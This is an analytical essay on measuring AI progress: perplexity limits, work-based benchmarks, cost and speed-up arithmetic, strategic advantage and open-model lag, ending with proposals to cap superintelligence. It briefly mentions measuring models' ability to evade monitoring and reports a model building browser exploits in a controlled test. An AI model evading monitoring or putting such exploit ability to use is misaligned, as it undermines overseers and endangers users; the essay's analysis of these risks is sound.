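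The third drawback is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning if they could not improve pretraining, and Kaplan says this "may be a more dangerous path". Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit could also weaken the link between loss and ability that made loss attractive as a measure, because companies would work as hard as they could on whatever the limit didn't cover.

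Pachocki's proposal partly allows for this, since it would base the limits on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan wants to track three further things: the overall ability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. So both accept that loss should be one measure among several, but they still disagree about how much to rely on it.

### How much would a limit slow progress?

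Ivanov tried to quantify the first drawback using 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured the perplexity of each one's base model (the model as it was after pretraining), with a correction for tokens, on text newer than any of the models' training data. A linear formula then predicted each finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its base model's log-perplexity and its release date.

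The formula fitted well (R² = 0.90). Among models with equal perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 index points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). Scores of the best open-weight models overall rose by 13.3 points a year. Progress at fixed perplexity was therefore 52% as fast as overall progress (interval 35% to 75%), and Ivanov infers that a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

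The estimate is qualified with "at most" because companies would respond. If they moved money and researchers from pretraining to later training, later training would probably speed up. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. The sample is small and excludes DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for the computer. Using models from only one company changed the estimate more than other variations did, but 52% stayed within the margin of error in every variation.

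The release date in the formula also reflects everything else that changed over those 18 months. Newer models may have been trained more on the kinds of test in the index, or on the answers of stronger models. Either would raise their scores at a given perplexity, but might not represent as much progress as a better training method.

Even if the 52% is exactly right, it means half as many index points a year, and the effect on ability depends on how much ability a point represents. Suppose again that ability doubles every 10 points. It would grow about 100-fold in five years at 13.3 points a year, but only about 11-fold at 6.9. The limit would therefore halve progress measured in points but cut progress measured in ability by about nine tenths. The choice of scale doesn't affect when AI will reach a particular score, which would take about twice as long under the limit.

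### People at next-word prediction

One way to test a scale of ability is to see where it puts people. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues compared people with language models at predicting the next token in text from the internet. One experiment counted how often the first guess was right. The other estimated perplexity, which is hard to measure in people because nobody can state a probability for each of tens of thousands of possible tokens, so participants judged between pairs of candidates instead. In both experiments, people did consistently worse than even small models such as GPT-3 Ada.

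AI had therefore passed human level in prediction error by 2022, but it was still far behind at most kinds of work. GPT-4, a much stronger model than Ada, came out the following year and had a time horizon of four minutes. Prediction error does not measure ability in general, since Ada had a lower error than the participants but could not have done any of their jobs.

People have little reason to practise predicting the exact next word. They read and listen to find out what someone means, and they rarely need to know whether the writer will choose "big" or "large", but every such choice counts towards a model's prediction error. Like reaction time in Lewis's example, prediction error can be measured precisely without being a measure of intelligence.

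The average also gives every token the same weight. Imagine a medical report of 1,000 tokens in which one word names the disease. A model that used to give the right disease a probability of 1% now gives it 99%, perhaps because it has learned to interpret the symptoms. Its loss on the report falls by 0.0046. Another model learns nothing about medicine but gets better at punctuation, and its probability for each of the report's 50 commas rises from 80% to 90%. Its loss falls by 0.0059, so it appears to have learned more than the first model.

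## Work done, cost and money as measures

Prediction error counts a comma as much as a diagnosis, though a hospital would pay far more for the diagnosis. Several measures of AI therefore start from work that people pay for. They include how often experts prefer an AI's work to a professional's, how many paid projects an AI completes acceptably, what share of a company's tasks or code AI handles, and how much time or money AI saves per usable result. Results can differ greatly between these measures. In autumn 2025, the best models scored nearly 50% on the first and 2.5% on the second.

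### Preferred work and accepted work

The first figure comes from GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI introduced in September 2025. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations, in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the tasks, which involve producing work such as documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Epoch AI explains that an expert in the field reads each task and ranks two unlabelled results, one from a model and one from a person.

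The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* reports that experts rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the human work in nearly half the tasks. In a later update, the top model's share was roughly 74%.

These figures include ties, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that AI and people are equally good. If two equally good professionals tied on a fifth of the tasks, each would win 40% and so win or tie 60%. The tasks are also only parts of a job, so a score of 74% doesn't mean that a model can do 74% of these professionals' work.

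The figure of 2.5% comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika 2025), which introduced a benchmark of complete freelance projects. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the benchmark has 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total. The projects include architecture, 3D design, animation, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good.

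The latest results, from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, are 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The Decoder reports 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project.

The best rate has therefore risen about sixfold, or by 13 percentage points, while the share of failed projects has fallen by only 14%. The sixfold figure is imprecise because the starting rate of 2.5% represents just six of 240 projects. Some of the rise comes from better equipment. In the latest tests, agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised their work and sent it back for revision.

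The kind of work probably explains most of the difference between the two benchmarks. GDPval tasks mostly involve written or tabular work, which language models are good at, and the models get all the instructions at once. Many Remote Labor Index projects require graphics or design software, which agents still operate badly. For example, one client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and its 3D model was crude and misshapen.

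The standards also differ. An expert comparing two reports can prefer the better-written one despite a weak chart, while a client may reject a whole project because one file is unusable. Suppose a project has ten parts and an AI does each part acceptably 74% of the time. If failures are independent, the pᵏ formula for chained steps gives a 5% chance that the whole project is acceptable.

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge it had calibrated on earlier models. The judge gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9% and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, more than twice the human figures. It still ranked the models almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But human evaluators found that Opus 4.8 completed a third more projects than GPT-5.5, whereas the AI judge's rate for Opus 4.8 was only 5% higher.

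Time horizons don't work on these projects either, because success does not fall as the time a professional needed rises. If anything, it rises slightly. The models still can't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. Human working time may be a good guide to difficulty in software but a bad one across remote work as a whole.

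### Cost per accepted result

OpenAI found that models completed GDPval tasks about 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts. The Decoder notes that these figures count only the model's running time and usage fees. An employer also has to check the work and pay someone to redo failed tasks.

Suppose an expert charges H for a task, an AI attempt costs c, checking it costs r, and the result is acceptable with probability p. If the employer tries the AI first and hires the expert whenever it fails, the average cost is

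c + r + (1 − p)H

If an expert charges $100 for a task, an AI attempt costs $1, checking it costs $20, and the expert has to redo half of the tasks, the average cost is $71 per task. The AI's attempt costs 1% of the expert's fee, but the employer saves only 29%. Trying the AI first saves money only if c + r is less than pH, where c is the cost of the attempt, r is the cost of checking it, p is the share of results that are acceptable, and H is the expert's fee.

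The average project in the Remote Labor Index cost $600. The Center for AI Safety allowed agents to spend up to $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to use. It chose these limits so that not too many projects would reach them. The last column of the table therefore gives the most that an accepted project could have cost, before the cost of any checking.

| Model | Automation rate | Spending limit | Most an attempt and check can cost and still save money | Cost per accepted project at the limit |
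|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 | $38 | $800 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $50 | $600 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | $95 | $950 |

Fable 5 completes the most projects, but if every attempt reached the limit, its accepted projects would also cost the most. Trying it on every project could then cost more than hiring people from the start. A client who can tell in advance which projects suit the model would do much better. On projects with an 80% chance of success, an attempt and a check could together cost up to $480 and still be worthwhile.

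### The arithmetic of shares

Companies often measure AI by the share of their work that it does. Suppose AI takes over a fraction f of the work and does it instantly, while the rest takes as long as before. Then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f)

If AI does 50% of the work and its share takes no time, the work goes twice as fast. At 90% it goes ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. Going from 98% to 99% doubles the speed, as does going from 0% to 50%.

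The fraction of a job that AI does has to be measured as a share of the time the job used to take. If a job consists of nine ten-minute tasks and one 90-minute task, and AI does the nine short ones, it does 90% of the tasks but saves only half the time, so the speed-up is 2 rather than 10.

People also spend time giving instructions and checking results. If this takes a fraction r of the time that the automated work used to take, the formula becomes

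speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + fr)

| Share of work AI does | No checking | Checking takes 20% of the old time | Checking takes 50% of the old time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

If checking AI's work takes 20% as long as the whole task took without AI, the speed-up cannot exceed a factor of 5, however much of the work AI does. Near that limit, better checking tools would help more than further automation.

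The formula fails altogether when AI does work that nobody would have done without it. If a team still spends 100 hours a week on its old work while AI builds internal tools that would have taken people another 100 hours, AI does half of all the work, but the old work is no faster. AI's share is 50% whether the tools are very valuable or nearly useless.

These problems all affect the claim that AI writes most of a company's code. If programmers spend 30% of their time writing code and the rest planning, testing and talking to colleagues, AI that instantly writes 90% of the code makes them only about 1.4 times as fast. Counting lines can also inflate AI's share. If AI builds half of the features but uses three times as many lines for each as programmers do, it writes 75% of the code.

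In June 2025 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that about 30% of the company's code involved AI suggestions, but put the resulting gain in engineering speed at about 10%. AI now writes much more of the code at leading companies, but the gain in speed still has to be measured separately.

Anthropic uses a better measure, the share of work weighted by human working time. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

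If that 26% became instant, the speed-up would be 1.35. For a speed-up of 1.9, the figure METR found for Anthropic's progress on its index, 47% would have to become instant. The two results are compatible, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, and METR measured benchmark scores instead of hours. But the 26% isn't independent evidence for the 1.9.

### How often OpenAI's agents succeed

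OpenAI publishes success rates for the tasks its researchers give to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) explains that an AI agent classifies each task as a success or a failure and estimates how long it would take a person. The rates exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes. Over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

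In November OpenAI used an updated method to produce figures that count only tasks completed without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives them.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents' success also depended heavily on the kind of task. Between August and mid-October, they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

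This makes the rise since March hard to interpret. Suppose agents always succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of the coding tasks. If researchers first gave them only the coding tasks and later made monitoring 39% of the mix, the overall success rate would rise from 25% to 46% even though the agents hadn't improved. Researchers who trust their agents more may also give them harder work, which would hide real improvement. OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may have affected the figures.

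Usage has grown even faster than success. In October agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase, according to The Rundown AI. But running time doesn't measure how much work gets done, since an agent that takes twice as long over the same task adds twice as much to the total. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become bottlenecks, as the speed-up formula implies.

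### Naam's comparison

Naam uses these data, and similar figures that Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model, to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. Naam converts the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to METR time horizons and compares those with the horizons implied by the companies' internal data. At 80% reliability, the benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

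Naam also compares the internal figures with the benchmark trend for the best models on 1 September, which gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons must be about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

We can roughly check this with METR's formula for the odds of success. If OpenAI's two groups of tasks have typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the success rates in the table give these horizons:

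| Reliability | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The October figure of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12. Naam also argues that horizons in real work are growing much more slowly than the benchmark trend, and the 80% row supports this. But the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than the benchmark trend. The 80% figures are also less certain, because they extend a line fitted to tasks of several hours down to tasks of about 15 minutes. Whether AI is improving slowly at real research therefore depends partly on the reliability level chosen.

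Naam lists three objections to the comparison. The first is that the Epoch index may not be the best starting point, since Naam uses it to predict time horizons instead of measuring them directly. This matters most for the ratios of 133 and 177, which depend on a horizon of 26.7 hours, because METR considers its own measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

Another objection is that some of the tasks people give to agents may be impossible. If a fifth were, removing them from OpenAI's October results would raise the 80% horizon in the rough calculation from 16 minutes to 44 minutes. This correction is large but much too small to explain a factor of 33.

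The third possible explanation is that Anthropic is far ahead of the other two companies. Naam has no comparable data from Anthropic and criticises the company for not publishing any. But the ratios of 33 and 41 compare OpenAI's and Google's models with the benchmark predictions for those same models, so a lead by Anthropic would not explain them.

A difference in whose hours are counted may explain more. METR's hours are for newcomers, who can need 5 to 18 times as long as people who know the project. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows its systems, that would account for most of the factor of 33, leaving a factor of about 2 to 7. Impossible tasks and messier instructions could plausibly explain much of the rest.

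Naam seems right that nobody should read a benchmark horizon as the length of task people can safely hand over to AI at work. The evidence that forecasts of rapid progress are wrong is weaker. If the gap between the two lengths stayed at a factor of 33, it would only delay a forecast, by about 18 months at the latest rate of benchmark progress. The argument works only if the gap keeps widening, and a few months of data on a changing mix of tasks can't establish that.

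### Asking people and timing them

Asking people what the agents are worth to them avoids the problem of classifying tasks. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. If a team's output is proportional to its size, 60% of the team with agents produces as much as the whole team without them, a speed-up of about 1.7. The median respondent would also give up 30% of the team's computing power, which implies a speed-up of 1.4 by the same reasoning.

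These are hypothetical choices, and people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. They took 19% longer with it, yet afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

METR began a second trial later that year with newer tools. Developers who returned from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. The 95% intervals ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits, so both included no effect.

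By then the experiment had become difficult to run. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and others held back tasks that they wanted to do with it. Suppose a developer's tasks are all equally long, and AI halves the time for a third of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI would save 17% overall, but if the developer held back that third, the trial would show no saving. METR therefore thought its new estimates were probably too low and started to redesign the experiment.

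Neither trial tested anything like the agents of late 2026, so their results are weak evidence about current speed-ups. The first trial is still a good reason to be careful with surveys, including OpenAI's.

### Money

Money avoids some of these difficulties. It has a true zero, and it can be added up across very different kinds of work, for which test points and hours of human time are not really comparable. People usually pay for results they want, so money tracks what they care about more closely than a benchmark score does. It is probably the least bad measure of how much AI contributes to the economy.

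Revenue is much worse as a measure of ability, because prices can change while a model stays the same. If the price of translating a document falls from $100 to $1 and people have twenty times as many documents translated, spending on translation falls by 80%, even though the AI has made translation far more useful to the world.

Spending can also overstate what AI contributes. OpenAI valued its median researcher's daily use of agents at $2,400 in October, 62% more than in September. This figure is what an outside customer would pay at list prices, not OpenAI's own cost or the value of the results. According to EconoTimes, the rise may partly reflect a switch to more expensive models. Subsidies also distort the figures. If a company attracts customers by selling $10 of computing for $5, those customers may buy a lot of work that they would not consider worth its full cost.

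Economic effects also take time to appear, because firms have to reorganise their work before they benefit. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks twelve possible signs that AI is transforming the American economy, and seven showed no evidence of it as of May 2026. This could mean that the models are not yet good enough, or that firms have been slow to use them. Someone who judged AI by its effect on GDP would notice a new ability only after companies had bought and learned to use it.

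The value of a model also depends on who else has one. In a lawsuit worth $100 million between two companies, an AI that raises one company's chance of winning from 50% to 60% is worth $10 million to that company if the other doesn't have it. If the other company buys the same AI and the chances return to 50%, both have paid for it and neither is better off than before, although each would lose $10 million by giving it up.

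## Which scales track strategic advantage

A strategic advantage is one that changes who wins a contest or what someone can do at all. A company with a better AI than its opponent in a lawsuit has such an advantage. A model that writes slightly better emails than its rivals usually changes neither, but one that finds a flaw in an encryption system before anyone else may change both.

Someone who reads that the best American model is 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one may conclude that the lead hardly matters. Others think even a small lead in AI could decide which country or company dominates. Both conclusions depend on premises that people seldom state.

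### Two arguments about small gaps

The argument that a small gap is a small advantage has three premises:

1. The gap in scores is proportional to the gap in ability.
2. The gap in ability is proportional to the advantage it gives.
3. The two sides are equal in everything else that matters, such as money, computing power and information.

The argument that a small gap can be decisive has three different ones:

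1. The contest magnifies small differences.
2. The side that is behind cannot catch up or defend itself in time.
3. The ability in question matters in that contest.

One good counterexample is enough to refute the general rule that a small gap in ability gives only a small advantage. It shows that a small gap can be decisive, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens.

A gambling model shows how the premises interact. Two companies compete in rounds, and the loser of each round pays the winner one unit of money until one of them has nothing left. If the better company wins each round with probability p and starts with a units against its rival's b units, then

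P(better company prevails) = (1 − rᵃ) / (1 − rᵃ⁺ᵇ), where r = (1 − p) / p

When the companies are equally good, the formula reduces to a / (a + b).

| Starting money, better company against rival | Equally good | Better company wins 52% of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 against 10 | 50% | 69% |
| 100 against 100 | 50% | 99.97% |
| 10 against 100 | 9% | 55% |

A 52% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of 14 Elo points, about a third of the American lead in March 2026. A 14-point lead helps somewhat in a short contest, is decisive in a long one, and can make up for having a tenth of the rival's money.

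But the edge has to last, because the contest takes about 2,500 rounds on average when each company starts with 100 units. If the rival learns to play equally well after 20 rounds, the better company will be ahead by only 0.8 units on average, and its chance of winning drops from 99.97% to 50.4%.

### Chimpanzees and people

Where human and chimpanzee DNA can be lined up, about 1.2% of the letters differ. There are about eight billion people and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, and the chimpanzees' survival depends largely on what people do. Some people conclude from this that a tiny difference in intelligence can bring enormous power.

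The 1.2% is a share of DNA letters, though, so it doesn't measure a difference in intelligence. It amounts to about 35 million letters. Most of these differences probably have little effect, but a single changed letter can cause a fatal disease. The comparison is a good reason not to infer a small advantage from a small percentage, but it doesn't show that a small gap in ability is decisive, because the gap in ability here may be large.

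The gap in power between humans and chimpanzees has grown while the gap in DNA has hardly changed. Twelve thousand years ago there were only a few million people, and they lived by hunting and gathering. Human power has grown since then mostly because there are more people and each generation has passed on its knowledge to the next. A person who grew up alone in a forest would have little advantage over a chimpanzee.

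The decisive difference between humans and chimpanzees, if there was one, may have been the human ability to learn from others well enough for knowledge to build up. Chimpanzees could not copy that ability, whereas AI companies regularly copy each other's methods. The gap between two leading models built in similar ways a few months apart therefore seems unlike the gap between humans and chimpanzees, unless one of the models crosses a comparable threshold.

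### Chess with a missing knight

In 2020 the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon played six games against Komodo, one of the strongest chess programs. Komodo started each game without a knight, and Smerdon won 5–1. Komodo's rating was roughly 900 points higher, so in normal games the Elo formula would have given Smerdon an expected score of about half a percent.

We would expect a player rated 280 points higher to score 5–1. The extra knight was therefore worth about 1,200 rating points in this match, though six games give only a rough figure. It would be worth much less to beginners, who often lose pieces by accident. Programs trained specially to play with a missing piece have since done much better against grandmasters, especially in fast games.

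Rating differences predict results only when both players start with equal pieces. The same caution applies to both arguments about AI, because a rival with more chips, better data or control of a key supplier might beat a company with a better model. A company with a small lead in ability might also win easily because it has those other advantages too.

### Markets where the best seller takes most

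In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen explained why a performer who is slightly better than another can earn many times as much. One singer's recordings can supply every listener, and they cost about the same to make as anyone else's, so few people have a reason to buy the second best. An AI model can also serve millions of customers at once, which suggests that the best one might take most of the market.

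Usage data only partly support this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to models from many companies. In August, eight of its ten most used models had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. One open-weight model scored two points below Claude Fable 5 on a general index and cost 30% as much. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the tasks that brought Anthropic's annual revenue above $65 billion.

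OpenRouter's data leave out customers who buy directly from a developer, and they measure usage rather than revenue. If an open-weight model handles 70% of requests at 30% of the price of a better model that handles the rest, it earns 21 units of revenue for every 30 the better model earns. The better model has 30% of the usage but 59% of the revenue.

The size of the lead also depends on the kind of work. According to Mozilla, Kimi K3 led Fable 5 in building websites but trailed it by 92 Elo points in professional knowledge work. A small lead in quality can be worth a lot where customers will pay extra for it, but so far it has not kept cheaper models out of the market.

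### What it meant to halve HAWK's strength

HAWK is a system for digital signatures, which prove that a message or website is genuine. It was a candidate for an American standard meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had effectively cut HAWK's key strength in half. The search took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

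Cryptographers measure strength in bits. A strength of n bits means that the best known attack takes about 2ⁿ steps, so the scale is logarithmic, like Elo ratings. Halving the strength from 64 bits to 32 would make an attack about four billion times easier.

For HAWK-256, the small version of the scheme, Anthropic expects an attack to take 2³⁸ steps, down from 2⁶⁴ before the discovery. Measured in bits, the scheme's strength fell by 41%, but the attack became about 67 million (2²⁶) times easier. A computer doing a billion steps a second would have needed 585 years for the old attack and would need less than five minutes for the new one. Anthropic's factor of two refers to the "effective keysize", because users would have to double the size of their keys to be as safe as before.

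The attack put nobody's data at risk, because HAWK was not in use and its larger keys are still impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would also cancel the attack's whole gain. But HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, and with larger keys it could no longer compete, so its designers withdrew it from the standardisation process.

The final step that brought this about may have been small. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) quotes Leo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, as saying that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. Daan van Gent, who worked on one of them, thinks only one modest step was missing. A person reached similar results later the same week. Anthropic had told the designers about its attack in June, so the model was probably at least a month ahead.

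Of the four cases, this one best supports the view that a small gap can be decisive. An attack that almost works does not break the system, so the last modest step determined whether the attack succeeded. A month's lead could also matter a great deal if the system were already in use and the attacker kept the flaw secret. The advantage would last until someone else found the flaw and users changed their keys.

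### Copies, speed, cost and reliability

A person can't be copied, but a company can run a model as many times as its chips allow. For jobs that it can split into separate tasks,

correct results per day = copies × attempts per copy per day × share correct

Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in one year (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Capacity to run agents grew faster because it also depends on things like how quickly chips can move data.

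Two hypothetical companies each had 1,000 agents a year ago, and 60% of the agents' results were correct. Over the year, Company A improved its model to 80% correct, while Company B kept its old model but expanded its capacity 4.6-fold.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 1,000 | 4,600 |
| Attempts a day, at 10 per copy | 10,000 | 46,000 |
| Share correct | 80% | 60% |
| Correct results a day | 8,000 | 27,600 |
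| Correct results, if people can check only 5,000 a day | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Solutions to a problem that A solves once in 10,000 attempts and B never | 1 | 0 |

B produces more than three times as many correct results as A if a computer can check them. If people have to check them, A is ahead because a larger share of its results are correct. Extra copies don't help B with a problem that its model can't solve.

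Extra copies also help little when each step of a job depends on the one before. A thousand agents can't finish a 30-step investigation a thousand times faster, but an agent that works twice as fast can finish it in half the time. Speed matters in races to find a flaw or respond to an attack, and a benchmark that reports only the share of tasks completed doesn't measure it.

Cost determines how many copies of a model a budget will buy. Mozilla estimates that the lowest price for a model as capable as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 60 in 45 months. The same budget could therefore buy about 60 times as many copies at the same level of skill.

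Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how many agents could run on the chips that manufacturers can produce from 2025 to 2027. Running day and night, agents based on the best current models could work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. That is about 33 to 170 million agents, because each agent would work 168 hours a week and an employee works about 40. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model.

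By Epoch AI's count, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If both countries ran the same model, the United States could run about seven times as many agents as China. But if the United States ran the best models and China ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, China could run roughly 1.6 to 8 times as many agents as the United States, assuming the chips are equally suitable. Whether that would be an advantage depends on how much of the work DeepSeek can do.

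### Leads counted in months

People also express a lead as the time by which one side is behind the other. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open-weight model's score on an index and looks up when a public closed model first scored at least as high:

lag = D − T(S)

An open-weight model's lag is the number of days between the date a closed model first reached its score and the date of the comparison. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in early December 2026, scored 337. The first closed model to reach that score was Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September. Kimi was therefore 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, although the model had not changed. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

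Measuring a lag requires only a ranking and dates, so it avoids most of the problems with units of ability. The result still depends on which abilities the index covers. Besides Raschka's figures, the table includes estimates from Mozilla, Epoch AI and a British government institute, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

| Who is behind whom | Ability measured | Lag | Source |
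|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model behind closed models, 3 December 2026 | General index | 93 days | Raschka |
| Best American open-weight model behind closed models, same day | General index | 177 days | Raschka |
| Open-weight behind closed models, from January 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed models | Time horizon | about 4.4 months | Mozilla |
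| Open-weight behind closed models | Cyberattack and defence | 4 to 7 months | Semafor |
| Open-weight behind closed models | Reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 months | Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* |
| Chinese behind American models, since 2023 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |

The lag between countries and the lag between open and closed models are easy to confuse, because many of the best Chinese models have open weights. Among open-weight models, China is about three months ahead of the United States by Raschka's measure.

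A lag doesn't show how far the leader has advanced since it was at the follower's level. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the example of GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on a general index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. By then, Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60. The lag would have been 3.4 months whether Fable 5 had scored 52 or 90, so it doesn't show how long GLM's developers will need to reach Fable 5's level.

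Epoch AI also gives open-weight models' average four-month lag behind closed models as 8 index points. At the trend of 14 points a year, 8 points would take almost seven months. The two figures may differ partly because closed models improve in jumps. The first closed model to pass an open-weight model's score usually passes it by several points. The lag in months counts only from that model's release, so it can understate the closed models' lead.

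Extrapolating a trend in the lag is risky too. In June, Dborin (2026, *Prediction*) drew a line through the shrinking lag on one index and projected that it would reach zero around 3 December 2026. The forecast was partly a joke, since the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months throughout. On 3 December, Raschka found a lag of 93 days on another index from the same testing company.

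Faster progress makes the same lag more important. If the leader's time horizon grows exponentially, then

leader's horizon / follower's horizon = 2^(lag / doubling time)

| Doubling time | Ratio of horizons after a lag of 4.4 months |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.5 |
| 5.5 months (Mozilla's figure for closed models) | 1.7 |
| 3.6 months | 2.3 |
| 1 month (hypothetical) | 21 |

Mozilla concludes that open and closed models can both do tasks of less than eight hours and that neither can do tasks of more than twelve, so closed models have an advantage only in between. This treats the horizon as a sharp limit. With the slope we found for GPT-5, a closed model with a 12-hour horizon completes half of 12-hour tasks, and an open model with a horizon 1.7 times shorter completes about 39%. The closed model therefore has a modest advantage on 12-hour tasks, and it keeps an advantage on longer ones.

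How much a four-month lead matters depends on what the leader can do in that time. It is long enough to run almost fifty searches like the one that found the attack on HAWK, one after another, but it would make little difference to a company developing a drug over ten years. The lag between public releases also leaves out the time a company spends using a model privately, as Raschka acknowledges. If the leader keeps each new model to itself for three months, its real lead is about three months longer than the public lag, unless the follower does the same.

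For some dangers, a model's lag behind the best models hardly matters. GLM 5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills. In a controlled test, it still built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. That ability is a risk to people with outdated browsers even though more capable models exist.

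### OpenAI's call for limits

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits would change over time. As in Pachocki's proposal, developers would need sufficient safeguards before passing each limit, and prediction error would help measure progress.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the essay doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen after a breach. The essay says only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a comment with the same title as the essay, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism seems too harsh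 for a first proposal, but a developer could not yet tell whether it was complying with the limits.

No existing scale can measure how far AI may exceed people. Prediction error ranks people below even small models, and neither time horizons nor a scale based on rarity can rate a task that nobody can do. A rule that AI may be at most twice as capable as people would therefore have no clear meaning.

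An ordinal scale is enough for setting a limit, however, because developers need a reliable way to tell which side of the limit a model is on, not how far it is from it. For example, they could agree to stop training a model once it reaches a stated prediction error on a shared text, or not to use a model that passes a stated test of AI research until the safeguards are ready. But the scale has to rank models correctly near the limit, and prediction error alone does not, as the comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 showed.

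The agreement would also have to define which people count. OpenAI would loosen the limits as human abilities grow. If "people" includes people who use AI, each new model could raise the limit for the next one, and the limit might never block a model.

A limit on each model's skill would not limit the number of copies. If the world's capacity to run agents grew another 4.6-fold in a year, companies that had stopped at the limit could run 4.6 times as many agents, and probably faster ones. This may be acceptable if the main worry is a single model that people can't understand. If the worry is how much research or hacking AI can do in total, the agreement would also need to cover computing power and how companies use it.

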